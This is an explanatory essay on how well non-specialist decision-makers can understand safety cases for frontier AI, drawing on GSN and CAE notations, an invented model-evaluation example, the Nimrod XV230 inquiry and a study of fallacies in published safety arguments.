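# How well boards, regulators and governments can understand safety cases for AI systems

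## What a safety case is and what understanding one requires

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually prepares it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or put an aircraft into service, and the people making the decision rely on it. Engineers write safety cases in nuclear power, aviation, rail, defence and offshore oil. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any property, such as security. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now write safety cases too. Several proposals and laws would put these safety cases before company boards and public officials who are not specialists.

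Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch for an AI model, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, preferred an objective in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for such models. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the developer has met the objective, and the system is presumed unsafe until they succeed. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, used a house brick to show why scope is needed. Almost anything is dangerous if used in the wrong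 way, so an argument that something is safe has to specify a context.

The practice grew up in Britain after industrial disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces it to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Companies that run British nuclear sites hold licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and a licence condition requires them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha made a similar duty for offshore operators the first of its 106 recommendations, and regulations of 1992 made it law. Until then regulators had relied mainly on fixed rules for design and construction. According to Kelly, there were rules and some concern for safety before Piper Alpha,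 but the operators had never shown that they had thought about safety systematically. The trade magazine Offshore Engineer pointed out that an operator can also follow fixed rules to the letter and do nothing more. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets the goal and the company, which knows the system best, has to show that it is safe. Safety cases did not replace all the detailed rules, and Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, shows that ministers expected to keep some. Safety cases have since spread to many industries, though researchers have produced little evidence on whether they work.

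### Two notations for the argument

Authors traditionally wrote safety arguments as ordinary prose. Kelly reprinted a paragraph from a real industrial case in which cross-references to other documents crowd out the reasoning, and he doubted that everyone on a project would take the same argument from such text. Engineers have devised diagrams to deal with this. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six elements:

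| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System X can tolerate the failure of any single component |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it | Argue that engineers have eliminated every hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence | The fault tree (a diagram of failures that could combine to cause harm) for hazard H1 |
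| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the meaning or reach of a claim or strategy | The list of identified hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Engineers have identified all credible hazards |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

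Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and justifications. No claim may support itself, even indirectly. The examples for context and assumption look almost alike, but the difference matters because eliminating every hazard on the list makes a system safe only if the list is complete, and in this example the author has assumed that it is.

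Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is named after its three main elements. Goemans and colleagues chose it for their AI template because the diagrams are simpler for newcomers. A CAE argument is built from a small set of standard steps. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, "the model is poor at finding weaknesses in real software" becomes "the model fails this set of test tasks". Evidence incorporation attaches a result directly to a claim, usually at the bottom of the tree. Each step depends on a side-claim that justifies it. For decomposition, the side-claim is that the narrower claims cover the whole of the broad one. For substitution, it is that the test tasks resemble the real work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges that authors often leave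 side-claims out of an outline to save space, and adds that a real case would have to spell them out and justify them.

Hawkins explains that in either notation the argument is mostly inductive, so the evidence makes the top claim probable but cannot prove it. There can always be a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument or refute a claim.

### A worked example

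Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model, Model M, and argues to its board that the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. This is called an inability argument. The example is invented, but its structure follows the template of Goemans and colleagues.

- Top claim: Model M gives a novice no substantial help in breaking into computers through faults in software.
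- Context: Model M is the version that the developer completed on 30 March, after a month of further training in programming. The public will use it through a website.
- Sub-claim about finding faults: Model M gives a novice no substantial help in discovering faults that nobody has reported. The evidence is a test report of 20 April. The model solved 4 of 50 tasks, and trainee security staff solved 20 on average.
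- Sub-claim about exploiting faults: Model M gives a novice no substantial help in writing code that attacks a known fault. The evidence is a test report of 3 February. The model solved 6 of 50 tasks, and the trainees solved 22 on average.
- Assumption: the tasks are close enough to real attacks that a model which fails them would be of little use to an attacker.

Both sub-claims have to hold. A novice can look up published faults, so help with exploiting them would be enough to do damage.

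The flaw is that the tests on exploiting faults took place in February, before the month of training in programming, which is the skill those tests measure. Nobody has tested the version that the public will use. The step from "solved 6 of 50 tasks" to "Model M gives no substantial help" therefore needs a side-claim that the further training left this ability unchanged, and the author neither states nor supports it. A reader looking for a weak point will probably settle on the stated assumption instead, because the scores look reassuring and the assumption is open to argument and labelled as such.

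The sub-claim may still be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) classifies doubts, which it calls defeaters, by the part of the argument they challenge. The dates create an undercutting defeater, because the February result is accurate but does not support the claim based on it. A record of a novice using Model M to write a working attack would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be direct evidence that the claim is false. A discovery that the scoring software had marked correct answers as failures would be an undermining defeater, because it would discredit the evidence itself.

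Flaws of this type occur in ordinary engineering. The GSN standard gives test results from an earlier version of a program as an example of evidence with a subtle relevance problem. Under the standard, reviewers should first identify the argument, then check that it is well formed, check that the author has expressed it fully, try to defeat it, and finally audit the evidence. The case for Model M would pass the check on form, which software could do, because every claim has something beneath it, nothing is circular and no piece is disconnected. Finding the flaw takes a person who compares the date on a test report with the date in the context and knows enough about AI to see why a month of training matters.

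### The argument, the diagram and the report

People use "safety case" to mean the reasoning from evidence to the top claim, a diagram of that reasoning, or a document that summarises it, and these can differ in quality. Kelly warned that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case, if the document contains no convincing argument. He had reviewed cases with hundreds of pages of analysis and almost no explanation of how that analysis related to the safety objectives.

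A diagram can also mislead. The GSN standard acknowledges that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, passes on Kelly's warning that complex, coloured diagrams dazzle people and make authors and viewers overconfident. Yet Kelly also reported that companies which adopted GSN found the argument easier for everyone on a project to follow, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?* repeats this almost word for word. The warning and the reported benefit both come from practitioners' experience, not from tests of readers.

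Most people who approve a system see little of the diagram. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on buying equipment safely, distinguishes the safety case, the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a given moment. The ministry's staff sign off only the report. The person who approves it receives a concise executive summary, a regulator receives far more technical detail, and diagrams of the argument go into the appendices. ONR describes a similar structure for nuclear sites, a pyramid with an overall safety report at the top that should make sense on its own.

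This is a reasonable way to handle a case that may run to thousands of pages, but it can leave out details that a reader needs to find a flaw. An honest executive summary of the case for Model M might read: "In testing, the model performed far below trainee level at both finding and exploiting faults in software." Every figure behind that sentence is correct, but the dates are missing, so a board member could not detect the flaw even by reading closely. How well a decision-maker can understand a safety case therefore depends partly on what the summary's writer chose to include.

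### Who reads a safety case, and what they decide

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. The author has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to assert each claim, and which doubts to disclose. Authors know the system better than anyone who will check their work and, according to the GSN standard, tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them. They may also write for the wrong audience. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator ONR announced that it wants safety cases to be working tools for the people who run a plant again, instead of documents produced mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

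A reviewer decides whether the argument holds and whether the evidence exists and supports it, then reports to somebody else. The meaning of a reviewer's signature varies. In the Ministry of Defence's vocabulary, a signatory who "agrees" a report accepts that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signatory knows, and one who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who "authorises" the report accepts responsibility. A board or minister who sees all three signatures could easily mistake them for three separate judgements that the system is safe.

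The regulator has to decide whether the company has met its legal duties and may go ahead. Sometimes the same regulator also reviews the safety case. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation and to look for a logical argument supported by evidence.

A company's board decides whether to release the system, delay it or restrict its use, and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Ministers seldom rule on a single case. They more often decide how much risk the public should bear, what powers the regulator needs and when the government should step in. No safety case can settle how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level as a value judgement that somebody else has already made, taking the system's benefits into account. The Ministry of Defence also separates the safety case from the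 decision to accept the risk. A safety case may properly conclude that equipment is not safe enough, and the duty holder, the person answerable for operating it, then decides whether to use it anyway.

### Four parts of understanding

All these readers need to understand the case, but a signature is weak evidence that they do. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to show at least that the people who made it understood their system. They think this inference is failing, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now generate documents that look coherent even when no one has understood the matter. They start from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that understanding is a commitment to a connected body of information, grounded in fact, that allows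 a person to draw further conclusions and perhaps to act. On that view, people show that they understand an argument by what they can do with it, and Barrett and colleagues list five such capabilities: explaining, reasoning, predicting, challenging and revising.

For the reader of a safety case, understanding can be split into four abilities, each open to testing.

Following the structure means knowing what the top claim covers and what supports it. A tester could ask a board member whether the top claim for Model M would still hold if the sub-claim about exploiting faults failed, and whether the case covers emails that trick staff into giving up their passwords. The answer to both is no. The case excludes such emails because its top claim is limited to software faults, so a reader who concludes that Model M poses no cyber risk of any kind has misread it.

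The dates in the example test whether a reader can notice what is missing or wrong. Testers can measure this ability by planting flaws in a safety case and counting how many a reader finds. They also have to count the reader's objections to sound steps, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every flaw.

Calibrated confidence is confidence that matches how often a person is right. If a calibrated reader gives each of many claims an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them should turn out true. Measuring calibration takes many judgements with known outcomes, and the catastrophes that safety cases deal with are too rare to supply them. Testers can instead ask questions whose answers they can check, such as whether a given argument contains a planted flaw or whether Model M would solve more than ten exploitation tasks in a new test. Good calibration alone is not enough, because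 if half the arguments in a set are flawed, a reader who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone which ones are flawed. Barrett and colleagues do not list calibration separately, but a decision-maker has to know how far to rely on an argument as well as what it says.

It is best to test in advance whether someone knows what new fact would change their decision. A board member who approves Model M should be able to say what score in a repeat of the February tests would make them withdraw approval. Another score of 6 out of 50 would repair the argument, while a score of 19 would put the model close to the trainees and refute the top claim. The Ministry of Defence expects its staff to question the whole safety case when evidence undermines an accepted argument, and they may have to take the system out of service.

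A person can have some of these abilities without the others. One board member might be able to draw the whole argument for Model M from memory but never compare the dates. Another might also fail to compare the dates, but suspect that the summary leaves a lot out, put the chance that the top claim is true at 60%, and ask for an outside review before voting.

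## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case approved without being understood

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two of its three phases, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team, which was also the customer, carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, gives an unusually detailed account in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) of what each organisation had read and checked before it signed.

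### Fuel beside a hot duct

The Nimrod was a military aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. Crews could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air piped from another engine through the cross-feed duct. According to an account of the accident by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, this duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment next to the No. 7 fuel tank. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the hot pipes were at 400 degrees.

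The danger built up in three stages, according to the Review's executive summary (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems, added an extra air-conditioning system that drew on the same hot air, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. During refuelling, surplus fuel could escape through a relief valve just ahead of the compartment, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

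Most of the wreckage disappeared, so we can only judge where the fuel probably came from. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely. BAE Systems replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). If the fuel did overflow, no part of the aircraft had broken, and inspecting it for faults would not have revealed the danger. Somebody had to study the design and ask what could happen when every part worked, and the safety case was the opportunity to do that.

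### What the safety case contained

Work on the safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, while the work was under way. The safety case listed a fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, as Hazard H73, but omitted the route that fuel could take from the relief valve, although crews had already reported fuel escaping from the valve. It also contained several false statements about the compartment and the duct, all of which made a fire look less likely or less serious. The following comparison draws on the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the Ministry created after the Review.

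| Statement in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protects the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| Crews use the cross-feed duct only when starting engines | The duct was in routine use throughout the flight, to supply the extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every part |
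| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Even a careful reader could not have found the first three errors without knowing the aircraft, because each statement is plausible and fits the others. A mechanic or flight engineer could have corrected them in minutes, but the authors did not consult the staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, where very few people knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

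Anyone who went through the hazard list could also have seen, without engineering knowledge, that the case was unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", without a proper resolution, and 30% "unclassified", without a risk rating. H73 was in both groups, so the percentages cannot be added together. Many of the open entries ended with little more than a vague recommendation for further work.

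### What each organisation checked before it signed

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems' representatives gave the impression that they had completed the task properly and that the customer could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. The company had planned the work badly and rushed it, which helps to explain the factual errors. Lack of understanding cannot explain the silence about the open hazards, because the company knew about them, and telling the customer would have meant admitting that the job was not done. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

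QinetiQ was supposed to guard against this, partly by checking that BAE Systems had judged the risks appropriately and had supplied evidence for the measures against them. It never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, where its staff asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ then signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports.

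It is hard to say which part of understanding failed at QinetiQ, because nobody there attempted any part of it. Its staff may have had the necessary skill. The length and language of the reports cannot be the main reason, at least not directly, because they only hinder someone who tries to read the reports. Haddon-Cave called the company's approach "lax and compliant", which suggests that approving the work was easier than delaying it. The signatory expressed confidence in an argument they had not seen, and the Ministry's team could not tell this from the signature alone.

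The Ministry's team had the reports but did not read them carefully. Its first failure was that it accepted a presentation instead of counting the hazards that were still open. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the project, with too little supervision. It also failed to follow its own safety management plan or to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case properly.

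The same team's second failure is more worrying, because this time its members did look at the hazards. In the third phase they took over the outstanding risks and rated them themselves, classifying H73 as "tolerable" on grounds that Haddon-Cave found inadequate and unrealistic. Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable". He said that a higher grade, which he now thought correct, would have led to further action. The team underestimated the likelihood of an explosion, since fuel leaks were common and the Ministry had the records to show it. It probably did so because it lacked skill in judging the hazard and believed it already knew the answer.

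In November 2004 the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the team still finished the safety case the following March with H73 rated as tolerable. It helps to know in advance what would change a decision. If the rating had come with a note that any failure of a hot-air duct would reopen the question, the rupture would have been hard to ignore.

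Financial and time pressure made all of this more likely. After the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, the Ministry reorganised the support of its aircraft several times, and the organisation responsible had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. Safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda", according to the Nimrod Review's chapter on the period (reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*). Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the Ministry had a "cavalier" approach to safety, and instead blamed its structure, culture and procedures.

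Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case was paperwork to record the fact. He thought this shared assumption was the fatal cause. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it looks, because the fleet did not have the permanent refuelling equipment for the first 20 years, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF was using them more heavily from the late 1990s. Such a record can show that a fire is rare, but not that it is rare enough. The assumption can also lead to confirmation bias, a fault that the engineer Nancy Leveson finds in safety cases generally.

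### "Paper safety" and seven traps

Haddon-Cave did not think that the Nimrod safety case was an isolated failure. He criticised military safety cases in general for "paper safety", by which he meant that people produced documents declaring equipment safe at the expense of making it safe. The Review lists twelve common faults. Several concern how people produce safety cases: they hire consultants who may never have seen the aircraft, leave out the crews and mechanics, spend more than the risk warrants, and ignore the effects of age. Others bear directly on what a reader can get from the result:

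- The documents are long and repetitive, sometimes so that a consultant can justify an invoice or so that the report lands on a desk with a satisfying thud.
- The language is obscure.
- Trivial hazards get as much space as catastrophic ones.
- The authors set out to argue that the aircraft is safe and do not ask why it might be unsafe.
- Auditors check that people followed the process and seldom ask whether the argument is any good.

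These conclusions come from one inquiry, not a survey of safety cases, but others had independently reached similar ones. Haddon-Cave pointed to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where witnesses said that railway safety cases were bureaucratic and that using consultants to produce them was ineffective. One witness said auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

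At the Nimrod handover, a short, clear report would not have helped an adviser who opened none of the reports. It might have helped the Ministry's team a great deal if the first page had given the number of open hazards. But the people who would have written that page had chosen not to give the number at the meeting.

The Review also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which had appeared in January 2008, well before Haddon-Cave reported. Haddon-Cave suggested that it should be compulsory reading for many of the people who sell safety cases. Kelly described seven traps:

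1. The apologetic safety case. The authors start after the design is final, when changes are expensive, and explain away whatever is wrong with it.
2. The document-centric view. People treat the document as the goal and forget the argument. Kelly thought this the biggest trap.
3. The approximation to the truth. The argument is tidier than the facts. For example, a diagram contains the claim that engineers have dealt acceptably with every identified hazard and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is much less simple.
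4. The prescriptive safety case. The authors work through a standard clause by clause or reuse an accepted structure, so every case looks alike.
5. Shelf-ware. Nobody consults the safety case after its approval.
6. The imbalance of skills. Organisations recognise that writing a safety case takes skill but overlook the skill needed to criticise one.
7. The illusion of pictures. Elaborate diagrams dazzle people, as ONR also warns its inspectors.

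The third trap is close to what happened at the handover, where the work was described as complete while 40% of the entries in the hazard list were still open. The sixth is often the most relevant to boards and regulators, because a weak argument is exposed only if somebody is able to challenge it. Nimrod is mixed evidence for the sixth trap. QinetiQ's staff did not get far enough for their skill to be tested, but the Ministry's rating of H73 does seem to be the work of people who could not judge the hazard.

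Haddon-Cave added two warnings about diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. He had seen some that were yards long, and he thought their complexity gave "false comfort". He also pointed out that the top box already contains the conclusion that the system is safe, so writers can end up working backwards from it. By his account, the customer approved the Nimrod case during a PowerPoint presentation one warm afternoon, and he thought slides led audiences to watch when they should be thinking. These warnings also rest on experience rather than tests of readers.

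### Bad practice or a bad method

Hawkins, who develops methods for writing safety cases at the University of York, draws a lesson from Nimrod that is more favourable to safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that a proper safety case would have saved the aircraft, and Hawkins argues from this that safety cases matter and that the fault lay in how people used this one. He also cites the Review's finding that the purpose of safety cases was clear but that there was little practical guidance on how to construct one. Haddon-Cave takes much the same view, calling safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly but adding that they can become a "comfort blanket" against facing the risks.

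This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because anyone can say after a failure that people applied the method badly. The method's supporters also need to show that ordinary organisations, with deadlines and budgets, can usually apply it well. The Nimrod safety case had an author with an interest in a favourable answer and readers who depended on that author for information. Better guidance would have helped with the errors of fact but would not have removed either condition.

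Haddon-Cave also had the benefit of hindsight when he claimed that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Once investigators know that a hot duct started the fire, H73 stands out from the other open hazards more than it may have in 2004. To prevent the loss, the Ministry would also have had to act on a correct assessment by changing the aircraft or restricting its use. Still, the claim is stronger than most made with hindsight, because the safety case already listed the duct as a fire hazard, and a visit to an aircraft would have shown that the fire suppression system did not exist. The source of the fuel is uncertain, but the statements in the safety case were false however the fuel reached the duct.

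Three organisations were involved in the Nimrod safety case and none of them checked the part that mattered, so several signatures do not guarantee several checks. One accident cannot show how often this happens. Inquiries examine the safety cases of aircraft that crash, not the accidents that good safety cases prevented, and equally poor cases may exist for aircraft that have never had a fire. To find out how common such failures are, or whether safety cases reduce accidents overall, somebody would have to study safety cases chosen without regard to what happened afterwards.

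### The proposal to write risk cases instead

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to keep the basic idea but call it a "risk case", so that people would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, had told him that no system is absolutely safe. They thought the argument for an aircraft should be that "the risks are controlled" and should identify where more work is needed. A risk case was to be succinct, home-grown (written in-house), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

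The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, noted with approval. The new name was one of the four that it refused. An outside panel later checked progress on the recommendations, and the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* sets out the replies and the position in 2012:

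| Recommendation | Ministry's reply in 2009 | Position in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | Rejected, because a new name would add confusion | The old name remains |
| Have one concise case for each aircraft type, owned by the regulator | Agreed in principle, but the officers responsible for operating the aircraft will own it | New rules are in force; the panel did not examine in detail whether cases are shorter |
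| Write the cases in-house | Agreed in principle, but industry will still supply the initial design safety case | New rules are in force |
| Give front-line crews and mechanics a major role | Accepted | They are increasingly involved, but practice is still developing |
| Define the case as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Accepted for aircraft, under the old name | The panel counts this as part of the regulations |
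| Identify the skills that make the Ministry an "intelligent customer" | Promised a review of personnel | The panel did not establish whether staff are effective in this role |

The Ministry also agreed in principle to seek repayment from BAE Systems for its part of the safety case, and accepted that PowerPoint is unsuitable for considering complex issues in detail.

The panel found it far easier to confirm that new rules existed than that anyone understood safety cases better. It had no clear answer on whether the documents had become shorter or whether the Ministry's staff could now judge what industry gave them, and those were the changes most likely to prevent another approval like Nimrod's. The Military Aviation Authority has since reported in its manual that its own audits found the development and use of safety cases "poorly defined and, consequently, poorly understood". Too many were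 still collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. The manual also keeps the older definition of a safety case instead of Haddon-Cave's simpler one.

The term "risk case" has since reappeared in work on AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that an influential paper on AI safety cases proposed that decision-makers review a risk case alongside the safety case, and that the International AI Safety Report repeated the idea. They object that the Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about Haddon-Cave's intention, but their first point needs qualifying, because the Ministry refused the name while agreeing, at least in principle, to most of what he wanted a risk case to contain. The Ministry never tried a separate document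 on the risks, so its experience is little evidence of whether one would help a decision-maker.

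## Three published safety cases searched for faulty reasoning

Most of the people who approved the Nimrod safety case never examined its argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) studied what happens when people read a safety case closely and look for mistakes. Earlier work on accidents had led them to suspect that safety arguments often contain fallacies, meaning steps in which the reasons do not support the conclusion. They found eight publicly available safety arguments, from fields including commuter rail and nuclear engineering, and chose three that a reader could follow without expert knowledge.

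Two of the four authors read each case separately, marked every step that looked faulty and wrote down why. They then compared notes and agreed which comments identified real fallacies. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Faults found by A | Faults found by B | Found by both | Different faults in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
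| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | Nine pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | Two pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Reviewer A marked a third step in the waste case as faulty, but both reviewers later agreed that it was sound. They found 45 different faults across the three cases, and only eight appeared on both lists.

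The totals probably make the two air traffic cases look worse than they were. Both were preliminary and could still have been corrected. The reviewers also read only the diagrams, so some of the support they found missing may have been in the prose that made up much of each document.

### What the faults looked like

The first case came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, which wanted to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft to make room for more flights. One part of the argument concerned the training of flight crews. In outline, it ran as follows:

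- Claim: there is sufficient direct evidence that the design of the training is valid.
- Three of the premises: specifications exist for various aspects of the training programme.
- The remaining premise: the only one of the four that bears on whether the design is valid.

A specification of what the crews will learn can be complete and still leave out something they need to know, so the three premises could all be true of a bad training course. They would instead support the claim that the planning is finished. In the diagram, however, the original claim looks well supported because it has four boxes beneath it. As with the outdated test of Model M, checking only the argument's form would not reveal the problem.

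The reviewers agreed more about the plan for a single European airspace, where the top claim was that "the airspace is safe". Two arguments supported this claim, one based on geographic areas and the other on the rules for the whole airspace. Neither covered what happens between areas, for instance when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next area. The whole airspace could therefore be unsafe even if every area followed its rules. Both reviewers found this fault in both arguments, which suggests that some large gaps are fairly easy to see.

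Both also thought the waste case the most convincing of the three, although it covered the next ten million years. It relied on a panel of experts to choose which uncertainties to study, but did not name the scenarios the panel rejected or explain why they were rejected. It described its treatment of uncertainty as conservative but gave no evidence for this. It also assumed that anyone who disturbed the site in the future would have roughly present-day technology, though Greenwell and colleagues conceded that it was hard to see how to avoid that assumption. The waste case may have been better argued than the others, or its prose may have hidden gaps that a diagram would have exposed. Comparing three documents on different subjects cannot show which explanation is right.

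### How much both reviewers may have missed

In the vertical separation case, reviewer A found 15 faults and reviewer B found 18, but only four of the 29 different faults were on both lists. The breakdown by type shows how little their findings overlapped.

| Type of fault | A | B | Both | Different faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that does not support the claim | 5 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
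| A general conclusion from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A conclusion that does not follow from the premises | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Irrelevant material | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing key evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four shared faults are of one type. Outside that type, A found ten faults and B found three, with none in common. Even four overstates the agreement, because the shared faults are the same mistake in four places. Of the 16 faults in the top row, 15 were instances of one inference repeated in the case. B marked every instance, while A marked the first few and then decided to ignore the rest. If the repeated inference counts once, A found twelve faults and B found four, with one in common.

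Low overlap is a warning that other faults remain. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This is the capture-recapture method, and people who inspect software have borrowed it to estimate how many errors they have missed. For two reviewers the formula is:

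estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) ÷ faults found by both

In this case, A found 15 faults, including 4 (22%) of the 18 that B found. If A also found 22% of all the faults, there were about 68 in total (15 × 18 ÷ 4). The reviewers would then have missed 39, more than the 29 they found.

That figure is not a reliable measurement. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, that one reviewer finding a fault does not affect the other's chance of finding it, that the reviewers record everything they notice, and that every item on the lists is a real and separate fault. Here A deliberately stopped recording, and 15 of the items were the same mistake. Counting the repeated inference once lowers the estimate to 12 × 4 ÷ 1, or 48, and one more shared fault would have halved that to 24. Without the repeated inference and the other fault of its type, the formula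 would divide by zero and give no estimate. The estimate could be too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults, or too high, because they seldom raise the same false alarms.

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more faults, not to compare the reviewers, but they remarked on how different the two lists were. They thought A had found a wider variety because A had more experience of logic. The reviewers agreed on the final lists together, so the differences come mostly from what each reviewer overlooked and much less from what they disputed. B's list was longer than A's but contained a third as many separate mistakes, so a board that receives one reviewer's report has reason not to judge the quality of the review by the length of the list.

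### Confirmation bias in authors and readers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes. Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, demonstrates it with a number puzzle he described in the Embedded interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*. He shows an audience the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to work out the rule by proposing further numbers. People propose 12, 14 and 16, hear that these fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. Told that this is wrong, they try 18, 20 and 22 and announce that the rule is to add two, which is also wrong. This can go on into the forties, until somebody proposes 137 to be awkward and learns that it fits too, because each number only has to be larger than the last. Every earlier guess fitted both the audience's rule and the real one, so the audience could not learn from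 those guesses which rule was right.

The same habit would make readers miss the fault in the training argument. A reader who expects the argument to hold will ask whether each premise sounds favourable, and all four do. The reader has to ask whether each premise could be true even if the training were bad to find the fault. Authors are probably more prone to the habit than readers, because their task is to reach the top claim.

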